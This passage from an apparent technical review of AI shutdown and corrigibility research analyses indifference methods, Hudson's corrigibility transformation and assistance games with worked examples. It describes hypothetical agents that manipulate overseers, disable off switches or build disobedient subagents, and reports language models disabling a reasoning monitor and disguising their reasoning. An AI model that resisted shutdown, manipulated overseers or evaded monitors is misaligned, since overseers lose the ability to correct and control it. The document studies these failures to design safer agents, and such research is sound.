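A more useful version would test whether the human would be worse off if the agent ignored the request and kept running. The honest bot satisfies this version, but the manipulative one does not. However, the theorem must then also assume that the agent has no private information about how things will turn out. Suppose a surgeon tells a robot to stop because, given what she knows, continuing has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2 and a 60 per cent chance of being worth −3, an average of −1. Stopping is worth 0. If the robot's sensors show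 which case it is in, it can continue only in the good one and average 0.8. The robot is then shutdown aligned but disobedient, no matter how uncertain it is about the surgeon's values.

### What if people changed their minds?

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed non-obstruction. Roughly, an AI is non-obstructive if activating it would not make people worse at achieving any of a range of goals they might have. Turner suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigible systems. People are unsure what they want and may build the wrong objective into an AI, so they need an AI that won't get in their way if their goals turn out to be different. In a comment, Michael Dennis suggested that an AI might have to be corrigible to be non-obstructive.

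Carey and Everitt turn these suggestions into a theorem. They keep the agent's policy fixed and replace two functions in the model: g<sup>U</sup> replaces the human's utility function, and g<sup>H</sup> replaces the function that determines the request. For example, someone who disliked the chatbot might come to like it (g<sup>U</sup>) and therefore stop asking it to shut down (g<sup>H</sup>). A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after each of them,

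E<sup>π</sup>[U] ≥ E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>].

The inequality has to be weak because an agent that is always off makes the two sides equal. A strict inequality would class that agent as obstructive, even though it is obedient and nobody ever needs to stop it.

Any obedient agent that ever keeps running would fail this test for some conceivable change. For example, if someone comes to dislike the conversation but keeps asking for more, the honest, obedient bot will give them more. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance. A pair g<sup>H</sup>, g<sup>U</sup> preserves vigilance under a policy if the human is still vigilant after the change for every draw of the random inputs in which they were vigilant before it.

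The theorem states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all vigilance-preserving changes.

One direction follows quickly from earlier results. If an obedient policy ensures vigilance, the human is still vigilant after any vigilance-preserving change, by assumption. The agent is also still obedient, because do(H = 0) overrides g<sup>H</sup>, and because the human's utility comes after the shutdown in the causal chain and cannot affect it. An obedient agent with a vigilant human does at least as well as shutdown, so the policy is non-obstructive.

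### Punishing every lapse

Carey and Everitt prove the converse by taking any policy that is disobedient or does not ensure vigilance, and constructing a change that makes it obstructive.

Suppose that the human sometimes fails to be vigilant. Let A again be the set of every k for which running is worse than shutdown. Leave the human's behaviour alone and give them the utility function

g<sup>U</sup> = −α if k is in A and S ≠ 0, and the old utility otherwise,

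where −α is lower than any value the old utility could take. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The change preserves vigilance. For k in A, running was already worse than shutdown and is now worse still. For any other k, utility is the same as before.
2. The agent runs for some k in A with positive probability. If it were always off there, running and shutdown would have equal value and k would not be in A.
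3. Let p be the total probability that k is in A and the agent runs. Expected utility now includes the term −αp, but the expected utility of shutdown does not depend on α.
4. A large enough α therefore pushes expected utility below that of shutdown, so the policy is obstructive.

Suppose that the human is always vigilant but the agent is disobedient. Then for some k′, the agent might keep running if someone set the request to "shut down" from outside. We can change the human's behaviour so that they ask for shutdown at k′, and set their utility to −α if the agent then runs. (Carey and Everitt attach this penalty to every ignored request, but attaching it at k′ is enough.) The human is still always vigilant, because anyone who asks for shutdown is vigilant by definition and nothing changes at any other k. The agent now ignores a real request with positive probability, so a large enough α again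 makes it do worse than shutdown.

This construction explains why the definitions require probability one. However small the chance that the agent ignores a shutdown request, some α is large enough to outweigh everything else the agent does. Suppose an agent ignores a request in one case in a million, and running it is better than shutdown by 1 in every other case. Running it is still at least as good as shutting it down if the ignored request is worse than shutdown by no more than 999,999. But the theorem covers every utility function, including one on which the ignored request is worse by a billion, and on that function shutting the agent down is better.

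Carey and Everitt argue that under any weaker requirement, there are possible worlds where the human suffers because they failed to control the agent. They are right, but in some of those worlds the human has values that no actual person holds. The earlier bound on small failures is still useful where people can agree on the worst possible loss, which is much easier for a chatbot than for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

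The range of utility functions also matters for Dennis's conjecture. Turner observed that an AI could be non-obstructive without being corrigible, for instance by going into hiding and replacing the little energy it had used. If that AI would ignore a shutdown request, the theorem counts it as obstructive, because one can imagine a vigilant person who wants it off above all else. Carey and Everitt describe their result as a partial confirmation of the conjecture. With a smaller, more realistic set of utility functions, an agent might be non-obstructive in some other way.

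### A user who just wants to be obeyed

The bot that manipulates and inverts is disobedient, so by the theorem some vigilance-preserving change must make it obstructive. Carey and Everitt give the example of a human who now just wants to be obeyed but behaves as before. They report that the bot then has an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 if it is off. The formula they print for the altered utility, g<sup>U</sup>(m) = h, cannot produce these numbers. A function that can is

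g<sup>U</sup> = 1 if S = H, and −1 otherwise.

Under this function, the human gains 1 if the bot does what they ask and loses 1 if it does not. The two kinds of user get the following results.

| User's original view of the conversation | Manipulated request | What the bot does | Utility | Utility if the bot is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes it | continue | stops | −1 | −1 |
| Enjoys it | stop | continues | −1 | 1 |
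| Average | | | −1 | 0 |

The change preserves vigilance because the only user for whom running is worse than shutdown, the one in the second row, asks the bot to stop. Shutdown alignment therefore does not guarantee non-obstruction, even under vigilance-preserving changes. The honest, obedient bot scores 1 under the same utility function because it always does what the user asks.

A more ordinary change has a similar effect. Suppose users keep their original values but learn to see through the manipulation, so that they ask the bot to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation. The bot still inverts their requests, continuing for those who want to leave and stopping for the rest, so the users' average utility falls from 1/2 to −1/2, below the 0 they would get from shutdown. These users are vigilant, since everyone who would be better off without the bot asks it to stop. The bot did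 well only because its model of its users was accurate, and they had no way to correct the bot when that model became outdated.

A user might also still enjoy the conversation but ask the bot to stop because they have an exam tomorrow. An agent that has learned what this user usually likes may carry on, while an obedient agent stops even if it doesn't know about the exam.

Carey and Everitt consider whether some other restriction on the changes might favour alignment. If every shutdown-aligned policy were non-obstructive under some restricted set of changes, every shutdown-instructable policy would be too, because shutdown-instructable policies are also shutdown-aligned. This comparison is between the two properties in general, so a particular aligned agent can still outperform a particular obedient one, as the bot with careless users does.

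### Changes that the theorem does not cover

The restriction to vigilance-preserving changes excludes people who come to want the agent off but do not start asking it to stop. It also excludes people who become less attentive and so miss a shutdown they need, which Carey and Everitt give as one way a change might fail to preserve vigilance. They also point out that someone who originally preferred the agent to stay on would always have been vigilant. Such a person's vigilance is no evidence of whether they would ask it to stop if they came to want it off.

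An agent's own influence can put a change outside the theorem's scope. Suppose every user enjoys talking to a chatbot, which has flattered them so much that they would keep asking for more even if they became bored. The bot would stop if asked. Since nobody would be better off without it now, all its users are vigilant, and the bot is non-obstructive under the theorem. If the users become bored, they will ask it to continue and lose 1 each. But they will no longer be vigilant, so the theorem does not cover this change. The change would count against the bot under Turner's original version, which depends on how people would actually act on each goal once the AI is running.

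Turner also used a different baseline, never activating the AI, whereas Carey and Everitt use shutting it down after it has already acted. They note that their version of non-obstruction is weaker than shutdown instructability, because an agent can outperform shutdown without being cautious. The agent that dismantled a town's pumps outperforms shutdown, since −5 is better than −10, although the town might have been better off never activating it.

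Caution does not fully close this gap, because it applies only to the values people have now. Suppose an agent cuts down an old orchard to build greenhouses, in a town where nobody cares about the orchard. Compared with never having activated the agent, the residents gain 2 if it keeps tending the greenhouses and 1 if it shuts down. The agent is cautious, and it would stop if asked. If the residents later come to value the orchard at 10, these values fall to −8 and −9. Running is still better than shutdown, so a vigilant resident need not ask the agent to stop, and it remains non-obstructive by Carey and Everitt's definition. But by Turner's comparison, the residents are 8 worse off than if they had never activated it.

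Requiring caution under every possible change of values would rule out almost any irreversible action, because somebody might come to value whatever the action destroyed. A usable requirement would have to cover only some changes of values, and the designer would have to decide which ones.

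## Indifference methods: removing the gain from influencing the instruction

Shutdown instructability and shutdown alignment describe acceptable policies, but neither provides a way to get an agent to adopt one. Indifference methods are meant to do this by adjusting the agent's reward so that it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown request. This removes one motive for manipulation, but it gives the agent no reason to keep its overseer well informed. The proofs that these methods work therefore have to assume that the overseer stays vigilant.

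### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues developed it in 2015. The designer writes two reward functions, R<sup>N</sup> for the agent's normal task and R<sup>S</sup> for shutting down when told to. If the human requests shutdown, the agent receives R<sup>S</sup> plus a compensating reward

f = E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1] − E[R<sup>S</sup> | H = 0].

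This is the difference between what the agent expects if nobody asks it to stop and what it expects if somebody does.

The agent in the earlier example expects 10 units if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. There is a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, and the agent can disable its off switch by giving up 1 unit. The compensation for shutdown is 10 − 0 = 10, so the agent now gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10 instead of 7, while disabling it is still worth 9.

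The compensation has to be the right size. With a flat reward of 5 for shutdown, the agent would get only 8.5 by leaving the switch alone, so it would disable the switch. With a flat reward of 15, it would get 11.5 by leaving the switch alone and 15 by making sure somebody pressed it.

In general, if p is the probability of a shutdown request, the agent's expected total is

(1 − p) E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1] + p (E[R<sup>S</sup> | H = 0] + f) = E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1].

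The probability p drops out, so the agent cannot gain just by making a request more or less likely. (Carey and Everitt's algorithm has R<sup>N</sup> where this sum needs R<sup>S</sup>, but their description fits the version here.) The compensation depends only on the agent's policy for its first decision, D<sub>1</sub>, so the agent can no longer change it when responding to a request at D<sub>2</sub>. A large enough penalty in R<sup>S</sup> for staying on then makes the agent obey if it can.

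### An agent that doesn't prepare for shutdown

Since only E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1] remains, the agent makes its first decision as though nobody will ask it to shut down. Suppose doing a task alone is worth 10, and building a subagent that ignores shutdown requests is worth 12. R<sup>S</sup> is −100 if anything is still running after a request and 0 otherwise. If the agent builds the subagent, the compensation rises to 12 − (−100) = 112, which cancels the penalty and leaves a total of 12, so the agent builds it. For the same reason, it would use no resources to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown.

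The agent would also give up its shutdown button for a trivial gain. Carey considers this problem in an earlier paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), where an agent finds another use for the button's parts. If that use were worth 0.1 in the example above, dismantling the button would be worth 10.1 and keeping it 10. One could raise the compensation to match whatever the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. But Carey points out that if an agent is always exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined. (An agent that lacks a preference between two options, rather than being indifferent, need not respond to small improvements in this way.)

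Utility indifference can reward an agent for causing some shutdown requests. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and shutdown requests are independent of its outcome. Then E[R<sup>N</sup> | H = 1] is 5. The agent can give up 1 unit to install an alarm that makes its operators request shutdown exactly when the project is failing. No request then means that the project is succeeding, so the expectation rises to 9. The agent therefore installs the alarm, and if the project fails, it receives compensation as though the project had succeeded. An alarm that accurately reports failure is harmless, but the formula would equally reward a trick that made requests coincide with bad luck.

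### Causal indifference

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a version that sets the request from outside. Causal indifference chooses the policy that maximises

E<sup>π</sup>[R<sup>N</sup> | do(H = 1)] + E<sup>π</sup>[R<sup>S</sup> | do(H = 0)].

The agent has to do well both in a world where somebody has set the request to "continue" and in one where they have set it to "shut down". A designer can weight the two worlds differently, but the agent's actions can't change those weights.

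This solves the subagent problem. Working alone scores 10 + 0 = 10, while building the disobedient subagent scores 12 − 100 = −88. No compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent has a reason to stay able to shut down. It also keeps its button, since 0.1 units of spare parts don't make up for a loss of 100.

The agent no longer buys the alarm either. Setting H to 1 from outside reveals nothing about the project, so the task is worth 5 without the alarm and 4 with it. The agent no longer gains by making requests coincide with failure, but it also won't give up any value to tell its operators that the project is failing. Carey and Everitt make the same criticism more generally. They argue that causal indifference gives an agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

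### What the absence of a control incentive shows

Everitt and colleagues' notion of an instrumental control incentive makes "nothing to gain from influencing the request" precise. Take an agent with one decision D, a reward R and an optimal policy π. For some other decision d, give a variable X the value it would have had under d, but otherwise leave the agent's decision as it was. Write R<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> for the resulting reward. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

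E<sup>π</sup>[R<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | o] ≠ E<sup>π</sup>[R | o],

where o is what the agent observes. In words, the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its reward.

The diagram alone is often enough to rule out such an incentive, because the incentive requires a directed path D ⇢ X ⇢ R, from the decision through X to the reward. If the diagram has such a path, some model with that diagram has the incentive, so no test that uses only the diagram can rule it out in more cases.

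The test can be applied to a shutdown problem by fixing the agent's response at D<sub>2</sub> and treating D<sub>1</sub> as the only decision. With an ordinary reward, the path D<sub>1</sub> ⇢ H ⇢ D<sub>2</sub> ⇢ S ⇢ R passes through the request, so the agent may have an incentive to control it. Under causal indifference, the reward depends on hypothetical requests that D<sub>1</sub> cannot affect, and no path to the reward passes through the real request. Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference in the same way, with the hypothetical request fixed at "continue". Their diagram is accurate only if the real request gives no information about how the task will go, which was not true of the alarm.

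An agent without an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown request gains nothing by changing the request, but it may still change it as a side effect of something else it does. Carey uses a broader term, impact incentive, for an agent's tendency to influence a variable whether or not the influence is useful to it. A chatbot that flatters people to get higher ratings could have an impact incentive on their shutdown requests without having an instrumental control incentive.

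### Conditions for shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt prove that each method produces an instructable agent under certain conditions. Both results use a shutdown reward of −k if anything is still running and 0 otherwise, for a suitable k.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first-stage policy that is best for the task, given no shutdown request, keeps the human vigilant | Every optimal policy keeps the human vigilant once k is large enough |
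| Ability to obey | The agent can still obey after any such first-stage policy | At least one policy is obedient |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | Every optimal policy is cautious once k is large enough |
| Requests | Both requests have positive probability under every policy | No condition |
| Result | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

The second row is the formal counterpart of the subagent example. Utility indifference works only in settings where doing what is best for the task cannot leave the agent unable to obey. Causal indifference requires only that the agent have at least one way to stay obedient, because the penalty then makes the agent choose it. It also secures obedience to requests that would not normally occur, because it scores the agent with the request set from outside in every situation.

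The proof for causal indifference makes k large enough to outweigh any gain from disobeying. Suppose the task reward lies between −10 and 10, and any policy that disobeys does so with probability at least one in a thousand. A disobedient policy then scores at most 10 − k/1,000, while an obedient one scores at least −10, so any k above 20,000 is enough. A smallest probability of disobedience exists because the model has finitely many policies, but the designer of a real system may not know it.

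The first row contains what Carey and Everitt call the bridging assumption, that an agent indifferent to the instruction leaves the human vigilant. This is plausible if manipulation takes effort and its only benefit to the agent is avoiding shutdown, because an indifferent agent would then have no reason to manipulate the human. But it is a large assumption, since keeping the human vigilant is much of what a designer wants from these methods.

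In the chatbot example, the assumption can fail even when manipulation gains the bot nothing. Suppose conversation time depends only on whether the bot is running. Manipulation then doesn't change the score under either method, so the bot that manipulates and obeys ties with the honest one. This tie violates the assumption, which must hold for every optimal policy. The honest bot would score higher if manipulation took slightly more effort than honesty, but the manipulative bot would score higher if flattery made conversations slightly longer.

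### When both methods choose manipulation

Carey and Everitt construct a case where manipulation has a small benefit of its own. Their printed functions do not produce the result they report, apparently because some symbols and coefficients were swapped. The following version produces that result and fits their description of the human and the agent.

- l is 1 if the human benefits from letting the agent run and 0 if they are better off shutting it down. A fair coin decides.
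- ε is 1 if the human is susceptible to manipulation and 0 if not. A second fair coin decides.
- d<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the agent manipulates the human.
- The request is h = l OR (d<sub>1</sub> AND ε), so manipulation can stop someone from asking for shutdown.
- The agent's second decision settles whether it runs, so s = d<sub>2</sub>.
- The human's utility is u = s(4l − 3), which is 1 or −3 if the agent runs and 0 if it is off.
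- The task reward is R<sup>N</sup> = γd<sub>1</sub> + s, where γ is any positive number, and the shutdown reward is R<sup>S</sup> = −s.

Under utility indifference, the agent compares γ + 1 for manipulating with 1 for not manipulating, so it manipulates. Causal indifference gives the same two scores, because an obedient agent gets a shutdown reward of 0 either way. Both methods then choose to obey the request. The four equally likely cases are:

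| Better for the human | Susceptible? | Honest request | Request after manipulation | Human utility if the agent manipulates and obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | no | continue | continue | 1 |
| Running | yes | continue | continue | 1 |
| Shutdown | no | stop | stop | 0 |
| Shutdown | yes | stop | continue | −3 |

The average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent is always off and 1/2 if it is honest and obedient. (Carey and Everitt give the loss in the last row as 4, but their average of −1/4 requires a loss of 3.)

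The agent is obedient and cautious, both requests can occur, and it can always shut down. Only the bridging assumption fails. The agent manipulates the human to gain γ, not to avoid shutdown, and would do so even if manipulation had no effect on the request. γ could be as small as 0.01, even though the manipulation leaves the human 0.75 worse off on average. Carey and Everitt suggest supplementing indifference with ways of informing the overseer, such as training an agent to spell out the consequences of its plans or having AI advisers debate them.

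### The corrigibility transformation

A more recent method gives the agent an explicit option to refuse shutdown and then makes refusal unattractive. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies this to updates of an agent's goal in general and treats shutdown as one kind of update. The method starts from almost any goal and constructs a new one in four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Each action then has two parts, a base action a and a choice i, which is 1 for accepting updates and 0 for refusing them.
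2. Predict Q(s, a, 0), the long-run reward under the original goal if the agent takes base action a in state s and refuses updates.
3. Pay the agent that predicted amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus δ for accepting. The new reward is R<sub>C</sub> = Q(s, a, 0) + δ if i = 1, and Q(s, a, 0) if i = 0.
4. Make the agent care only about this immediate reward, and pay it when the agent chooses, before the action takes effect.

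Free refusal makes any costly way of blocking updates a waste under the original goal, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. For example, an agent can walk straight to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to a button that disables the tile. With invented values and a bonus of 8, the rewards might be:

| Route | Response to updates | Original goal | Transformed goal |
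|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | refuse | 20 | 20 |
| Direct | accept | 4 | 28 |
| Via the button | refuse | 17 | 17 |
| Via the button | accept | 17 | 25 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If it could not refuse, it would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown.

Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive updates sent through designated channels never changes which actions are optimal. The main theorem states that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on which goal the agent has. The theorem also states that, under the same condition, the agent does as well by the original goal's standard until the first update request as an agent that pursued the original goal directly. The performance result assumes that outcomes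 depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. This assumption would fail if, for example, people inspected the goal and treated the agent differently as a result.

An extension deals with subagents by penalising the creation of any that are not corrigible. It relies on a known list of the actions that create such subagents, and Hudson leaves open how to draw up that list in general.

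### Experiments with the transformation

Hudson's first experiment placed an agent in a small grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to its target, one of which represented a designated channel. Each tile sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. The agent could refuse signals only from the designated tile. Reaching the target was worth 32 before discounting for time. Hudson trained 64 agents for each of five set-ups and tested them in four versions of the grid. With both tiles active, the results were as follows, in per cent of runs.

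| Set-up | Reached the target | Disabled the designated tile | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 11 | 3 | 0 | 89 |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 86 | 11 | 75 | 9 |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 86 | 11 | 78 | 6 |
| Refusal not possible | 48 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary training | 88 | 11 | 78 | 6 |

Since signals came only 90 per cent of the time, the transformed goal did about as well as possible. When the experimenter switched off both tiles, agents with this goal reached the target in every run, so the method did not stop them from doing their task. Forbidding refusal alone is not enough, because most of the agents that could not refuse disabled the designated tile instead.

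The 9 per cent figure for the large shutdown reward is weaker evidence about incentives. Accepting shutdown earned a reward of 128 and reaching the target earned 32, so an agent that maximised its reward would have accepted. These agents had failed to learn which behaviour earned more, perhaps because all the agents were first trained on examples of refusing shutdown.

In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit could trigger an update to their goal. The large reward worked much better here than in the first experiment. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update 95 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with 74 to 96 per cent for agents with a large reward. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

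Hudson also tested three language models on 64 coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor read their reasoning, and Hudson told the models that it would stop their code from running if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero. However, that prompt also included an explicit instruction not to disable the monitor and omitted the one to avoid getting caught. The result shows that the models followed the new prompt, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if developers trained a model on the transformed reward.

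### What Hudson's definition leaves out

Hudson's formal definition does not require an agent to accept updates. For example, suppose a goal rewards the agent with one unit for each update it refuses and assigns no value to anything later. The agent's best action is always to refuse, whether or not the goal is guaranteed to survive an update, so the goal counts as corrigible. The transformed goal leads the agent to accept updates because of the bonus δ, which is not part of the definition.

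The definition also covers only designated channels. In the first experiment, the agent was meant to disable the other shutdown tile. This protects an agent from strangers, but a corrigible agent might also block an operator who reaches for an emergency switch that nobody had designated.

An agent may also block a designated channel by accident or for some unrelated benefit. Hudson notes that the method does not strictly discourage an agent from preventing updates when doing so leaves it no worse off, so disrupting the channel has to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. If the agent could profit from the button's spare parts, as in Carey's example, the transformed goal would favour dismantling the button, because Q(s, a, 0) would be higher.

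Shutdown instructability requires obedience, vigilance and caution. Hudson says that the transformation provides obedience and that the original goal can supply the other two, so a designer would have to specify vigilance and caution in that goal. Without them, the transformation fails in Carey and Everitt's counterexample too. Manipulating the human raises the predicted task reward by γ whether or not the agent accepts updates, so the transformed agent manipulates the human and then accepts whatever request arrives. The human's expected utility is again −1/4.

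## Assistance games: obeying because the human knows more

Unlike indifference methods, assistance games give an agent a reason to want shutdown requests to be well informed. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility, which the human knows and the agent does not. A shutdown request is therefore evidence about what the human wants, and an agent that disabled its off switch would lose that evidence. This reason to obey weakens as the human becomes less reliable or the agent becomes more confident about what the human wants.

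The general form of an assistance game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from their behavior. In the cooperative version, the human and the agent share the human's reward, which only the human knows at the start. In Carey and Everitt's terms, a CIRL agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility, E<sup>π</sup>[U], given its beliefs about the human's values.

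### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a small case. A robot has a plan that is worth U<sub>a</sub> to the human, while switching off is worth 0. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. A perfectly rational human lets it continue exactly when U<sub>a</sub> is positive, so the three options are worth

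- E[U<sub>a</sub>] for acting at once;
- 0 for switching off;
- E[max(U<sub>a</sub>, 0)] for waiting.

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth 4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. The expected value of acting is 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. The expected value of waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is 2.8, because she stops the plan if it is bad.

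Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 2.34, so the robot still waits. At 45 per cent, it is 0.73, so the robot acts without asking. Waiting and acting are equally good at an error rate of about 39 per cent.

The same threshold determines whether the robot would obey a request to stop that it had already received. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the request raises the probability that the plan is bad from 30 to 79 per cent. Continuing would then be worth −3.9 on average, so the robot would stop. At 45 per cent, the request raises the probability only to 34 per cent. Continuing would still be worth 0.56 on average, so the robot would ignore her if it could.

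The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

The last row describes the traditional agent, which takes its reward function for granted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such an agent has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

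A constant error rate is pessimistic in one respect, since people probably misjudge close calls more often than disasters. If the human wrongly blocked 45 per cent of good plans but let through only 5 per cent of bad ones, waiting would be worth 1.45 and the robot in the first row would still wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) points out a different problem, which is that a robot that is very unsure what the human wants will ask so often that it is of little use.

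Thorstad answers Thornley's argument that competent agents will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown by treating a shutdown request as evidence. An agent may prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to be off, because the request is a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic. In Thorstad's version, however, the human speaks before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button, so the argument does not show that the agent would let the human speak. The off-switch game does show this, but only if the agent expects the human to be reliable enough.

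### When a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned

Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever stopping is better on the human's information, under four conditions:

1. The agent learns the human's values from what it observes.
2. Its decision D<sub>2</sub> settles whether it shuts down.
3. The human never asks it to shut down when running would be better.
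4. The agent knows everything that the human knows when making the request, apart perhaps from the values covered by the first condition.

The first and last conditions matter most. Together, they mean that the agent knows at least as much as the human. If running were worse than shutdown given what the human knows, it would also be worse in at least one of the situations the agent can tell apart, and an agent that maximises the human's utility would have shut down in that situation. The third condition adds obedience, because if people never ask needlessly, a request means that running is no better than stopping.

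These conditions are almost the opposite of those in the off-switch game, where the robot waits because the human has information it lacks. Here, the agent already has any information a request could provide, so it doesn't need to wait for one.

### An agent that manipulates people and decodes their answers

An agent can also gain this knowledge by manipulating someone and working out what they would have said without the manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's three-option example, the agent's success depends on its model of the human. Their printed details do not quite match their reported scores, but the following version matches them closely.

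- The human prefers option 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third. Option 0 is shutdown.
- The agent decides whether to manipulate the human, hears which option they ask for, and then picks one.
- Shutdown is worth 0. Running is worth 1 if the agent picks the preferred option and −1 if it picks the wrong one, plus 0.01 if it manipulated the human.
- Without manipulation, the human asks for what they prefer. The agent believes that manipulation shifts the answer up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0.

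An agent that obeys without manipulating scores 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases, an average of 2/3. An agent that manipulates and then undoes the shift picks the same options and also collects the bonus, for an average of 0.673. But if manipulation actually shifts the answer by two, this agent decodes the answer wrongly every time.

| Preferred option | What the human asks for | What the agent picks | Utility |
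|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shutdown) | 2 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 1 | 0 (shutdown) | 2 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 (shutdown) | 0 |
| Average | | | −0.66 |

Plain obedience still scores 2/3, because it does not depend on how manipulation would have changed the answer.

With a bonus this small, the agent manipulates only if it is more than 99.5 per cent sure of its model, because it risks losing about 1.33 to gain less than 0.01. The payoff formula printed in Carey's thesis has a bonus of 1, which gives scores of 4/3 and 0 and makes manipulation worthwhile at any confidence above 50 per cent.

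In this version, switching from one human to the other does not preserve vigilance, although Carey and Everitt present it as doing so. The person in the first row asks for option 2 but would be better off with the agent shut down. Even so, this agent, like the chatbot that manipulates and inverts, does well only while its model of people is accurate.

### Unreliable humans, mistaken priors and agents that have finished learning

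Carey and Everitt credit Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) with the objection that a CIRL agent may ignore instructions from a less rational human. The human's error rate has this effect in the off-switch game. Defenders of CIRL can reply that disobedience helps the human in such cases, which is true on average if the agent's beliefs are right. But people also need an off switch for when those beliefs are wrong.

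Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* concerns that case. Suppose the robot from the off-switch game starts out 99.9 per cent sure that its plan is good, when the plan is in fact bad, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. Her request to stop raises the robot's estimate that the plan is bad from 0.1 per cent to only 1.9 per cent, so it would rather continue. Repeating the request may not help, because the robot can attribute both requests to the same misjudgement. If the robot had started by giving a bad plan zero probability, no evidence would change its mind.

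An agent that becomes certain about what the human wants through ordinary learning also has no reason to obey mistaken requests, because it learns nothing new from them. Arbital, an online reference work, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A designer could keep the agent uncertain by making it ignore what it has learned, but that would make it less useful. Otherwise, the agent will eventually stop deferring to an unreliable human.

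Thorstad treats CIRL as a standard solution to the shutdown problem but notes that Neth (2025) disputes it. One general difficulty is that the argument assumes the agent will update its beliefs when people give it instructions. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) concede that an agent might update in some other way or decide not to update at all, and they regard this as an open problem.

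### When the agent knows things that the human does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows how good the plan is. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a partially observable version, in which each side may have private information. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Nayebi later built his multi-part reward on this version.

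An example shows how this can happen, and why giving the human more information may make the agent defer less. Suppose 80 per cent of a robot's jobs are routine and worth 1 each. Each of the rest is risky, and equally likely to be worth 3 or −5. The robot knows which kind of job it has but cannot tell the human.

At first, nobody can predict how a risky job will turn out, so a risky job is worth −1 on average. The robot can switch itself off when the job is risky and ask permission when it is routine. The human knows that the robot asks only about routine jobs, so the human always agrees. The average value is then 0.8, and no other policy does better.

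Now suppose the human sees a good or bad sign before each job, which predicts the outcome only if the job is risky. The robot should ask about risky jobs, because the human can stop the bad ones, which raises the average value of risky jobs to 1.5. But if the robot also asked about routine jobs, the human would refuse any job with a bad sign, since it would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average. The robot therefore does best by asking about risky jobs and doing routine ones without permission, which averages 1.1. If it never acted without permission, it could average at most 0.8.

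The human is perfectly rational and the robot has exactly the same goals, yet her extra information gives it a reason to bypass her. The problem would disappear if the robot could tell her which kind of job it had. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that differences in belief also undermine their own guarantees, and leave the problem to future work.

### Learning what people want from their choices

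Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game by modelling how the robot learns. The human first chooses between pairs of options and sends her choices to the robot, which uses them to estimate her utility function. The robot then recommends a new option to replace the status quo. It can implement the recommendation, do nothing, or defer to her. She may choose wrongly when two options are close in value.

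| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always chooses correctly | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the amount of uncertainty and error |

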